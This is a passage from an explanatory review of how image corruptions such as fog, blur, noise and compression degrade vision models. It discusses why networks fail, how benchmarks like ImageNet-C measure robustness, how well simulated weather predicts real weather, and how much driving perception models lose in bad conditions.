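# Image Corruptions and the Reliability of Vision Models in Safety-Critical Use

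## What is an image corruption, and how does it make a vision model fail?

An image corruption is an unintended degradation of a picture. It can come from the environment, the sensor, the operator, or later processing. Examples include fog on a motorway, water on a lens, a patient moving during a scan, and a file compressed too much. Computer vision models, which learn from example images to recognise what a picture contains, usually make more mistakes on corrupted images than on clean ones, and this difference is called the performance gap. The gap matters most when a machine or a clinician acts on the model's output, because someone could die if a car misses a pedestrian in fog or a screening program misses a tumour on a badly focused slide.

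Nearly all current vision models are neural networks. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its outputs match the labels on the example images. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the older family, slide small filters across the picture. Vision transformers came later and compare patches from all over the picture. Much of the research on corruptions uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, and ResNet-50, a fifty-layer CNN that is a standard test model in the field.

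### What the models do, and how they go wrong

Classification gives a whole image one label, such as "malignant". Detection draws a box around each object and gives it a class and a confidence score. Segmentation labels every pixel, which outlines regions such as a drivable lane or a stroke lesion.

A missed detection (false negative) is an object that is present but that the model does not report. A false detection (false positive) is a model's report of an object that is not there. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model identifies as positive, calculated as true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it identifies as negative, calculated as true negatives divided by the sum of true negatives and false positives.

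Specificity works for scans, where each healthy patient counts as one negative, but not for road scenes, because nobody can count the places in a picture where a pedestrian is absent. Detection researchers instead pair sensitivity, which they call recall, with precision, the share of the model's detections that are correct. A detection usually counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by enough, often half of their combined area. Lowering the confidence threshold finds more objects but usually adds false detections. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes, and a perfect detector scores 1. Average precision can fall because the detector misses more objects or because it makes more false detections. The score alone doesn't distinguish these faults, which have very different effects on a car's braking.

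### From the scene to the file

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) divides a vehicle camera into lens, body, colour filter, sensor and image signal processor, and lists what can fail in each. Lighting and air can also corrupt the image before it reaches the lens, and compression can corrupt it at the end. Medical imaging devices rely on quite different physics, but most of these stages have a counterpart in them.

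**Light.** A road camera collects few photons at night, so its pictures are noisy, meaning that their pixel values contain random errors. Some of this noise is unavoidable because light arrives as discrete photons whose number fluctuates, and the fluctuation is larger relative to the signal when there are fewer photons. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) also attributes part of the noise in clinical images to low light, and it treats variation in illumination as a separate family of corruptions.

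Atmospheric corruptions come from the medium between the camera and its subject. Fog is the standard example on roads. Microscope images are also taken through a medium, and *MedMNIST-C* (2024), a set of simulated medical corruptions, includes air bubbles and stain deposits on pathology slides.

Dirt, ice, condensation and flare all alter a vehicle camera's picture at the lens. In pathology, the usual fault is poor focus. *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* tested a diagnostic model on slides blurred in sixteen steps. Pathologists still found the first two steps tolerable, but the model missed 372 of 50,000 tumour patches at the first step and 2,476 at the second.

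Corruptions that arise at the sensor include dead pixels and banding, a pattern of parallel lines, both listed by Ceccarelli and Secci. A faulty detector element in a CT scanner produces rings around the centre of the image, and *Improving Artifact Robustness for CT Deep Learning Models Without Labeled Artifact Images* (2025) includes these rings among its distortions. Motion blur also arises at the sensor when the camera or the patient moves during the exposure, which smears each point of the scene along the path of the movement.

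Errors in processing a sensor's raw output can also corrupt an image. Each light-sensitive cell in an ordinary camera records only red, green or blue, and the processor interpolates the other two colours. If that step or the noise reduction fails, the network receives an image unlike those it was trained on. An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies and computes the picture from them, so one spike in the raw data puts stripes across the whole image. *Hetero-modal learning and corruption-resistant hetero-modal inference for joint segmentation* (2026) uses such spikes and Gibbs noise as training examples. Gibbs noise consists of ripples that appear beside sharp edges when the scanner records too few frequencies.

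**Compression.** Vehicle cameras compress stills and video, which discards fine detail. Hospitals have a stronger reason to compress, because a tissue slide at high magnification produces up to 48 MB per square millimetre, according to *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency*. Most archives therefore store slides in lossy formats. The pathology model in the stress test tolerated compression surprisingly well. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, stayed above 0.95 down to a JPEG quality setting of 15%, far below the usual 80%, and then fell suddenly. Yet the same model missed tumours when images had a level of blur that pathologists accepted, so whether an image looks acceptable to a person is a poor guide to whether a network can cope with it.

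### The fog model

Fog does two things at once: it removes light coming from the object, and it adds light that the droplets scatter into the camera from elsewhere. The standard model has one term for each:

I(x) = J(x)·t(x) + A·(1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β·d(x))

Here I(x) is the brightness the camera records at pixel x, and J(x) is the brightness it would record in clear air. The atmospheric light A is the brightness of the fog where it is too deep to see through. The transmission t(x) is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera, d(x) is the distance to the object in metres, and β is the attenuation coefficient per metre, which is larger in thicker fog.

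Visibility follows in a few lines. Take an object against the horizon sky. The horizon is so far away that its t is practically zero, so its brightness is A. The contrast of the object is the difference between its brightness and the horizon's, divided by the horizon's:

C = (J·t + A·(1 − t) − A) / A = t·(J − A)/A

The factor (J − A)/A is the contrast at close range, so fog multiplies contrast by t = exp(−βd). For a black object, J = 0, so the contrast changes from −1 to −t. If the lowest contrast an observer can see is 5%, the object disappears at the distance V where exp(−βV) = 0.05, which gives V = ln(20)/β, or about 3/β.

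The 5% threshold is a convention. In 1924 the physicist Koschmieder proposed 2%, which would give a visibility of 3.9/β. *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guide to instruments, explains that aviation settled on 5% because a pilot looks for runway markings against terrain, a much weaker contrast than a dark object against the sky. Scripps Institution of Oceanography (1979) also found that 5% agrees well with the visibility that meteorologists report. Both thresholds are based on human eyesight. A network may lose an object at a higher contrast, so a visibility of 300 metres does not directly give a camera's detection range.

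Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) point out in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* that fog by definition means a visibility under 1 km, which corresponds to an attenuation coefficient β of at least about 0.003 per metre. *SynFog* (2024), a simulated driving dataset, uses β values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, which correspond to visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres. At the middle value, a car 100 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast and a car 200 metres away keeps 14%. Researchers still use this fog model. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) builds its fog with it, but its "heavy" fog has a visibility of 300 to 500 metres, which is no denser than the middle level in *SynFog*. Giving severity in metres makes such comparisons possible, since a label like "heavy" can mean different visibilities in different datasets.

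The model assumes one constant A, which is reasonable by day but wrong at night around headlamps and street lights. It also assumes that fog is equally thick everywhere. According to WMO, the link between transmission and visibility holds for fog droplets but needs more care in rain, snow or blowing sand.

### Why networks fail

No observer could avoid part of the loss, because fog weakens the signal until noise hides it. In principle, software could undo the fog by solving the fog equation for the clear scene, which gives J = A + (I − A)/t. But dividing by t also amplifies the noise in I, by a factor of twenty at the limit of visibility, where t is 0.05. Blur weakens fine detail in a similar way.

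People, however, recognise many objects in images that networks get wrong, at least the networks of the 2010s, so lost information cannot fully explain the failures. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) offer what they call perhaps the simplest explanation, that networks lack robustness because training does not require it. A network can use any pattern that predicts the label. They trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered images. Accuracy exceeded 30% when only the coarse structure remained, which looks like blobs of colour to people, and reached 50% when only the finest detail remained, which is nearly invisible to them. A network that relies on such cues becomes unreliable when the weather removes them.

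The same filtering idea helps to sort corruptions by what they damage. Noise and blur mainly affect fine detail (high spatial frequencies), while fog and loss of contrast mainly affect coarse structure (low frequencies). This explains why training on noisy images helps against noise and many kinds of blur but hurts on fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues also found a result that this doesn't explain. When they trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, accuracy on the most severe simulated fog fell from 74% to 46%. Fog's effect evidently depends on more than its frequencies, and the theory is better at describing trade-offs than at predicting which training will help.

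#### The dispute over texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, proposed a more specific explanation, that networks rely more on texture than on shape. They made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and asked people and networks to identify them. Among answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 only 22.1%. They then retrained the network on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random artworks, which makes texture useless as a clue. Its share of shape answers rose to 81%, and it outperformed the ordinary network on almost every distortion they tried, with blur as the exception. The explanation was attractive because weather and compression disturb texture before they disturb outlines.

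That explanation has not held up well. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, trained networks on line drawings extracted from photographs. This increased the preference for shape even more than the repainted pictures had, but it did not consistently improve robustness to corruptions. Their most robust training mixture put natural texture back in, which strongly reduced the preference for shape. They credit the robustness to the variety of styles in the training images and regard shape preference as a by-product. The experiments covered only twenty ImageNet classes and a small network, but they separate shape preference from variety of styles, which the 2018 study had changed together.

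Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticize the original test. The false texture covered the background as well as the object, it carried fragments of outline, and the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes. Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. Without texture, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When the picture was cut into small squares and shuffled, which destroys local shape, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. Modern networks and training methods closed much of that gap, and one recent CNN kept 65%.

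Shuffled squares do not occur on roads or in hospitals, and the filter that removed texture was chosen because it preserves edges, which real blur does not. The two camps perhaps agree more than their papers' titles suggest, because older CNNs depend heavily on small local cues, whatever we call them, and blur and noise damage those cues. Medical models may differ again, since in the same study they depended most on colour, which would make them more vulnerable to shifts in staining or lighting.

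#### Statistics that no longer fit

Many CNNs contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal z to (z − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation computed from the training images. Corrupted images produce signals with a different mean and spread, so the stored values no longer normalise them correctly, and every later layer receives numbers outside the range it learned to handle.

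This explanation is easy to test, because one can replace μ and σ without retraining the network. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, re-estimated them on unlabelled corrupted images, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy on those images from 39.2% to 50.7%. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently reports the same effect. The network scores about 76% on clean ImageNet, so this small change closes roughly a third of the gap between clean and corrupted images and leaves the rest unexplained. The benefit disappeared in networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and the largest of them got slightly worse.

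#### Too few bad pictures

That last result points to the training data. ImageNet consists mostly of decent photographs, and driving data has long been skewed the same way. Sakaridis and colleagues used synthetic fog because real foggy images are hard to collect and label, and their real-world test set contained 101 images. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) found that training on one distortion does not generally improve results on others.

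By contrast, collections scraped from the web are full of blurred, noisy and over-compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that newer models' good results on older corruption tests may therefore reflect familiarity more than general ability. They designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 models on them. Results varied widely and many models did badly, but the best matched or outperformed the best of 19 human observers, so the older finding that people always cope better no longer holds for these tasks.

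The explanation that fits the most evidence is that models are trained on too few corrupted images. It is consistent with Mummadi and colleagues' finding that variety in the training images matters more than reliance on shape, and with the fact that new normalization statistics stop helping in the Instagram models. It does not explain what changes inside the network. Even web-scale training data may include very few images of foggy junctions at night or MRI scans with a spike in the raw data.

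### What a corruption is not

A corruption is one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Other kinds of shift need different tests and remedies.

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an image, computed to fool a particular model and often too subtle for a person to notice. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over the degradations that occur in practice, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst change within a small size limit. Corruption robustness does not guarantee adversarial robustness. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites a proof that a network can withstand random noise and still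 be vulnerable to attack.

A corruption changes how an image looks but not its correct label. Statisticians write this as a change in P(X), the distribution of images, while P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the image, stays fixed. In very dense fog, P(Y|X) changes too, because the image no longer determines the label. Unfamiliar objects, such as an overturned caravan, cause a different problem, since the picture may be perfectly sharp but the model has no label for what it shows.

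Population differences concern the people in the images rather than image quality. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* describes a model that did worse on data from outside its home institution, Duke. Patients at Emory University were younger than those at Duke, and 27 of 103 cases at Emory were malignant, compared with 36 of 78 in the Duke test set and 447 of 449 in a third collection.

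Corruption is hardest to distinguish from acquisition shift, which *Causality matters in medical imaging* defines as the effect of different scanners or imaging protocols. The two overlap when the new scanner is noisier than the old one. But a new scanner can also produce better images and still lower a model's accuracy, because the images differ from the old scanner's. Kilim, Olar and colleagues (2022), in *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift*, name variation in tissue and in doctors' labelling as sources of shift in addition to the machine's physical settings. A model's bad results at a new hospital therefore can't be attributed to poor images before someone has checked the patients, the scanner settings and the labels.

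## How is the loss measured, and do simulated corruptions predict real ones?

Researchers usually measure the performance gap by using software to add corruptions to clean test photographs and counting how many more mistakes a model makes. They simulate corruptions such as fog because nobody can photograph a street in fog and then again a second later without it. The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. Many later driving and medical tests copy its design.

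### How ImageNet-C works

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, which are not used for training. Three of the corruptions add noise, four add blur, four imitate weather and light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast changes, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each comes in five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions.

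The simulated corruptions are rough imitations of real ones. The frost corruption lays a semi-transparent picture of frost over the photograph, and the fog corruption adds a randomly generated cloud pattern. An ordinary photograph does not record distance, so the simulated fog cannot thicken with distance as real fog does.

Severity is a number from 1 to 5 with no physical unit. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the range as "negligible to pulverizing", and some images at the top of it may no longer contain enough information to classify. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering what image models represent, leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object. A low score at that level therefore does not always indicate a flaw in the model.

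Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, because a model trained on them looks more robust than it is. They supply four others for tuning, one of which imitates rain or mud spattered on the lens.

### The corruption error

Some corruptions cause many more mistakes than others, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hardest ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. For one corruption, the corruption error is

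CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

A model can improve on this score while corruption costs it more. Here are invented error rates, in percent, for one corruption:

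| | Clean | Sev. 1 | Sev. 2 | Sev. 3 | Sev. 4 | Sev. 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 60 | 72 | 82 | 91 | 95 | 400 |
| Older model | 30 | 40 | 52 | 66 | 80 | 92 | 330 |
| Newer model | 20 | 26 | 42 | 62 | 80 | 90 | 300 |

The older model's corruption error is 330/400, or 82.5%, and the newer model's is 300/400, or 75%, so the newer model is more robust by this score. But corruption adds more to the newer model's error. The older model's error rises from 30% on clean images to an average of 66% on corrupted ones, an increase of 36 points, while the newer model's rises from 20% to 60%, an increase of 40 points. The increase is larger because the newer model improved on the older one by 10 points on clean images but only 6 points on corrupted ones.

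Hendrycks and Dietterich offer a second measure for this purpose, the relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error at each severity before dividing:

Relative CE = (E₁ + … + E₅ − 5·E_clean) / (A₁ + … + A₅ − 5·A_clean)

It gives 90% (180/200) for the older model and 100% (200/200) for the newer one. Real networks show the same pattern. ResNet-50's mean corruption error is 76.7%, much better than AlexNet's, but its relative score is 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks.

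Which measure to use depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two models for a foggy road should compare their errors in fog, where the newer model in the example makes fewer. The relative score is more useful to someone who has approved a model based on its results on clean images, because it indicates how much those results overstate its performance in poor conditions.

Neither score is a good measure of how well a model will perform in a particular place, because both weight all 15 corruptions equally, regardless of how common each one is there. Snow and frost make up two-fifteenths of the result even for a camera in a desert city.

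### Where current models stand

The strongest models now do well enough on ImageNet-C that it hardly distinguishes them. Li and colleagues tested models on a version with 16 broad classes instead of the usual 1,000 and found that the results had levelled off. They also found that, on a standard measure of distance between image collections, ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION, a large collection of web pictures used for training, while their own artificial distortions were about 70 from it. This supports their view that models trained on web images have already encountered the older corruptions. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces a large image encoder trained without labels, reports the best ImageNet-C robustness among the leading encoders it compares.

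Other recent results are much worse. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP, a widely used model trained to match web images with their captions, averages only 25.7% accuracy over the 15 corruptions, with 55.0% under changed brightness and 13.0% under Gaussian noise. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that simulated frosted glass lowers the ImageNet accuracy of a larger CLIP model by 9.4%. Small models remain fragile too. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two vision transformers, slimmed down to save computation, on a harder successor to ImageNet-C. At the highest severity, they scored 60% to 67% on one kind of noise but only 18% to 19% on a pattern called inverse sparkles.

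These figures do not form a ranking because they come from different tasks and severities. Choosing among 16 classes is far easier than choosing among 1,000, and a model adapted to ImageNet has an advantage over one that knows the classes only by name. ImageNet-C can fairly be called saturated for the best large encoders on the easier version of the task, but that does not mean it is saturated for the small networks that fit into a car or a portable scanner.

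### Does robustness carry over to unaltered photographs?

A good ImageNet-C score is useful in practice only if it helps predict how a model performs on images without simulated corruptions. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran the largest early check of this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, testing 204 models in 213 conditions. One condition was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

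Models that do better on ImageNet also do better on ImageNetV2, so a raw comparison would mostly show which models are good in general. Taori and colleagues removed this effect. They fitted a curve β through the models without special robustness training, which predicts accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the old one. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

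ρ = (accuracy on the new set) − β(accuracy on the old set)

Models that resist corruption unusually well were only slightly more likely to have a high ρ on ImageNetV2, which suggests that corruption tests don't measure a general kind of robustness. The correlation was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted better than the average did, but training on them gave no substantial benefit on the new photographs. More varied training data was the only thing that helped on several of the natural test sets, and the benefit was small. At best, it reduced the loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6% to 7.5%.

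This is strong evidence against treating ImageNet-C as a measure of general robustness, but much weaker evidence about whether simulated weather predicts performance in real weather. ImageNetV2 is a new collection of ordinary photographs, and a model could perform badly on it even if its accuracy in simulated fog predicted its accuracy in real fog. Taori and colleagues say they do not want their paper to become an argument for abandoning corruption research.

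### Simulated weather against real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made the more direct comparison in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They trained segmentation models on Cityscapes, a set of city street scenes, and tested them on both simulated and real corruptions. For the simulated ones, they applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes images at severity 3, because they considered level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. For the real ones, they used ACDC, a set of driving images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

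Average scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.759, but the results for single conditions varied widely. Simulated snow predicted real snow well, with a correlation of 0.867. Simulated fog predicted real fog poorly, at 0.349, and simulated frost predicted it better, at 0.680. The correlation between simulated brightness and real night was 0.270, which is unsurprising because the corruption imitates changes in daylight. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers need not photograph bad conditions, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the claim, but the results for single conditions are too mixed to support it.

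Part of the overall correlation of 0.759 may have nothing to do with weather, because a strong model will tend to do well on both tests. Taori and colleagues removed this effect of general ability, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, so the two studies are compatible. A correlation also concerns only the order of the models, so it could be perfect even if every model lost three times as much in real fog as in simulated fog. An engineer who relied on the simulated loss would then greatly overestimate how safe the car was.

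The size of the loss is what Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R-Bench*, compared. They drove about 700 km around Beijing in the winter of 2023–24 with a camera, two radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They labelled 10,117 frames in 151 sequences of about 20 seconds. One part of the set shows clean conditions, another shows real bad conditions, and a third contains clean scenes that they altered with existing simulation software. They trained a camera-based detector on the clean part and tested how well it located cars in three dimensions. Higher scores are better:

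| Condition | Real | Simulated (three programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 to 31.4 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 to 22.4 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 22.7 to 30.6 |
| Strong light | 22.4 | 15.5 to 31.5 |
| Blur | 15.0 | 23.3 to 29.6 |

With a fourth program, Robo3D, the detector scored exactly 38.8 in every condition. It also scored 38.8 with all four programs in a test of sensor misalignment, which they simulate by moving the lidar points without changing the image. This is almost certainly the detector's score on unaltered images, in which case real fog lowered the score by 31 points and the other three programs' simulated fog lowered it by between 8 and 16.

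Part of that difference may come from the scenes, because the simulated fog was added to clean recordings, while the real fog was recorded on other roads with other traffic. In the misalignment test, which Wang and colleagues attribute to uneven roads and speed bumps, real frames scored 15.8, which is 23 points below the unaltered images. Different scenes, a tilting camera, or labels carried over from a displaced lidar can evidently lower the score by that much without any fog. *S2R-Bench* shows that simulated results can be far too optimistic, but it cannot show how much of the error comes from the simulated fog itself.

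In other cases, the simulation was too harsh. A lidar detector scored 54.1 in real light snow but 15.1 to 33.2 in simulated light snow. The error also depended on how the model was trained. When Wang and colleagues trained the camera detector on real bad conditions instead of clean ones, it scored 21.5 in real fog and a close 18.9 to 20.0 in fog from the same three programs. Engineers can't correct simulated results by subtracting a fixed safety margin, because the right margin varies with the sensor, the weather and the model's training.

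Some newer benchmarks try to make the simulation more realistic. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test for models that count people in crowds, calibrates its simulated rain and snow against labelled pictures of real weather. For each weather type, it uses two statistics that distinguish bad weather from clear, and their values at every simulated severity must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. This rules out absurd settings but, as *CrowdCC* acknowledges, does not show that the models that do best in simulated weather also do best in real weather.

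### What a filter leaves out

Better graphics would solve only part of the problem, because bad conditions change more than the look of a picture.

Real corruptions often occur together, but ImageNet-C applies them one at a time. On snowy days in Beijing, Wang and colleagues recorded frames that were blurred by mist as well, which formed because of the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. Two mild corruptions can cause a failure that neither would cause alone. Suppose a network needs 15% of an object's contrast to detect it. It can still detect the object through fog that leaves 20% of the contrast, or through a dirty lens that halves it, but together they leave 10% and the network misses the object.

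Real corruptions can also persist over time. A drop of water on the lens hides the same part of every frame until something removes it, whereas random noise differs from one frame to the next, so a system that combines several frames can average much of it out. Tests on single photographs do not measure the effect of this difference. Hendrycks and Dietterich made a companion dataset, ImageNet-P, in which each photograph changes slightly over more than 30 frames. When the picture gradually changed in size, an 18-layer ResNet's prediction changed between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time. This test reveals unstable predictions, but it does not imitate a windscreen that mists up over several minutes.

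The people and objects in an image also differ when the corruption is real. Drivers in fog slow down and switch on their lights, and pedestrians in heavy rain put up hoods and umbrellas. Wang and colleagues mention cars covered in snow, which software does not reproduce by adding snowflakes to a summer recording. In a hospital, patients who cannot lie still during a scan may be sicker than those who can, so artificially blurred scans of still patients may show less severe illness than scans blurred by real movement.

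The missing physical units are easier to fix. No one can work out from "severity 3" how far ahead a car would detect a pedestrian. Simulated fog with a known visibility, as in *SynFog*, allows that calculation, but simulating the fog requires the distance to every object in the scene.

### What a controlled set is good for

A filter changes only one thing in a picture, so if a detector finds a cyclist in the clean frame and misses her in the filtered one, the corruption caused the miss. In *S2R-Bench*, differences between scenes leave the cause in doubt. The filtered image can also reuse the labels from the clean image, where people can still see what is there, and another laboratory can repeat the test with the same settings.

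*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) describes how one such set was made. Aher mounted a forward-facing action camera inside a car and drove through towns, countryside and motorways in Michigan on two days in April 2026. He turned off stabilisation and low-light enhancement so that they would not mask flaws in the footage. He then cut one 128-frame clip, a little over four seconds long, from each of ten recordings, three of them made at night. Software blurred faces and number plates before he added any corruption, so that the blurring would not alter the severities.

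He then applied 12 corruptions at five severities to each clip, producing 600 corrupted clips. The corruptions adapt the ImageNet-C approach to a car's camera. Motion blur follows the direction of travel, and other corruptions simulate glare, rain streaks, wrong exposure, and drops or dirt on the lens. Every corrupted frame lines up with its clean original pixel for pixel. A data file records the settings for each clip, such as the angle of the rain or the JPEG quality, so anyone can recreate the clip.

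*DRIVE-C* shares some of the weaknesses of ImageNet-C. Its severities are numbers from 0.08 to 0.75 with no physical unit, and it has no lidar or second camera to provide the distances needed to calculate visibility. Each clip receives only one added corruption, although fog added to a night clip does combine two difficulties. The ten short clips come from two days in one state and cover few of the conditions a car will encounter. They have no boxes or outlines around objects, so a researcher can count how often a detector's output changes but must add labels to know whether it missed a real pedestrian.

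Aher also gives every clip a "sensor health" value between 0 and 1, calculated from the severity setting and a fixed weight for each corruption. The value falls steadily as severity rises, which he takes as confirmation that the measure works. But the formula guarantees this fall, so it is not evidence that a detector's performance falls at the same rate.

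## How much do driving perception models lose in bad weather, darkness and glare?

On the best-known simulated tests, camera-only driving models typically lose 30% to 55% of their score, averaged over all corruptions, and snow alone can cut it by more than 80%. Those figures come from models published before 2025. Newer systems that plan the car's path directly or answer questions about the scene in words often look steadier, partly because they can do well on some tests without using the image much.

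In a driving system, a detector places a 3D box around each road user and estimates its position, size, heading and speed. Other parts of the system find the lanes, mark the free space the car can move into and estimate how far away everything is. A planner turns all this into a path for the next few seconds. Many systems combine images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above, and derive these outputs from it.

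### Simulated corruptions of 3D detection

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, by Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), describes the broadest of the earlier tests. They designed 27 corruptions, each at five severities, and applied them to three public driving datasets. They tested 11 models on KITTI-C, which uses 24 of the corruptions, 10 on nuScenes-C and three on Waymo-C, which both use all 27. Many of the corruptions affect only lidar.

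nuScenes-C tells us the most about cameras. On KITTI, the best camera-only detector scored just 11.5 out of 100 on clean images, which left little to lose. nuScenes has six cameras that cover the full circle around the car, and the camera-only detectors do much better there. These are their average precision scores out of 100, with BEVFusion, which also uses lidar, for comparison:

| Model | Clean | Average corrupted | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sun | Gaussian noise | Motion blur |
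|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 23.9 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 17.2 | 4.0 | 10.2 |
| DETR3D | 34.7 | 18.6 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 34.7 | 14.9 | 11.1 |
| BEVFormer | 41.7 | 22.8 | 5.7 | 25.0 | 32.8 | 41.7 | 15.0 | 19.8 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 61.0 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 64.7 |

Snow was by far the most damaging corruption for the three camera-only models. It was worse than motion blur for all three, and noise was worse than motion blur for two of them. Dong and colleagues conclude that corruptions caused by motion do the most damage, but that result mainly reflects errors in how software corrects lidar data for the car's own movement.

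The simulated glare behind the sunlight column was probably too mild. DETR3D and BEVFormer scored no lower under it, whereas the camera detector in S2R-Bench scored far lower in real strong light than on clean images. Different scenes may explain part of that drop.

RoboBEV concentrates on surround-view cameras. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, applied eight corruptions at three severities to nuScenes images and tested 33 models, 30 of which use only cameras. The corruptions are brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, reduced colour depth, failed cameras and lost frames. (They also call their image set nuScenes-C, but it is a different set from Dong's.) The score combines average precision with errors in each box's position, size, heading and speed. The last four columns give the share of the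 clean score that each model kept:

| Model | Clean score | Average corrupted score | Fog | Motion blur | Darkness | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 42.2 | 29.9 | 93% | 63% | 66% | 45% |
| BEVFormer (base) | 51.7 | 31.3 | 79% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Sparse4D | 54.4 | 29.9 | 71% | 46% | 46% | 42% |
| SOLOFusion (fusion) | 53.8 | 34.7 | 83% | 68% | 49% | 26% |
| BEVerse (swin-t) | 46.7 | 22.7 | 60% | 57% | 13% | 14% |

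Across all the models, those that score higher on clean images also tend to score higher on corrupted ones, but there are exceptions. Sparse4D beats DETR3D by 12 points on clean images, yet the two score the same on corrupted images, so an engineer who chose Sparse4D for its clean score would see no benefit in bad conditions.

Xie and colleagues attribute many of the worst results to errors in estimating depth. BEVerse and SOLOFusion estimate how far away each pixel is and use that estimate to place objects on the map. If snow or darkness spoils the estimate, a car can appear in the wrong place even though the network has recognised it. The other three models in the table skip this step, and their scores fell by a smaller proportion in snow.

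Fog looks mild in both benchmarks, probably because their simulated fog, like ImageNet-C's, does not thicken with distance.

### Which outputs suffer most

RoboBEV also tested models that produce other kinds of output. TPVFormer divides the space around the car into small cells and labels what fills each one, which shows where there is free space. It kept 89% of its score in fog and 72% in darkness but only 37% in snow. Another such model, SurroundOcc, kept 58% in snow. A model that draws vehicles on a map from above kept 71% in fog, 57% in darkness and 51% in snow. SurroundDepth estimates distance, and its average error rose from 28% of the true distance to 42% in snow. At 50 metres, that would mean an error of 21 metres instead of 14.

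These scores use different scales, so they can't be used to rank the outputs, but snow is the worst weather or light condition for every output. None of the scores covers lanes, since RoboBEV's map test covers vehicles, and neither Dong's benchmarks nor ACDC, the main set of real images, scores lane markings.

### Real fog, rain, snow and night

For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected 4,006 real images by driving around Switzerland for several days, with about 1,000 each for fog, night, rain and snow. They drove each route again in clear daylight and used GPS to match every image with a clear one of the same place. Annotators could then label a pavement under snow or a wall in the dark by looking at the clear image. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image.

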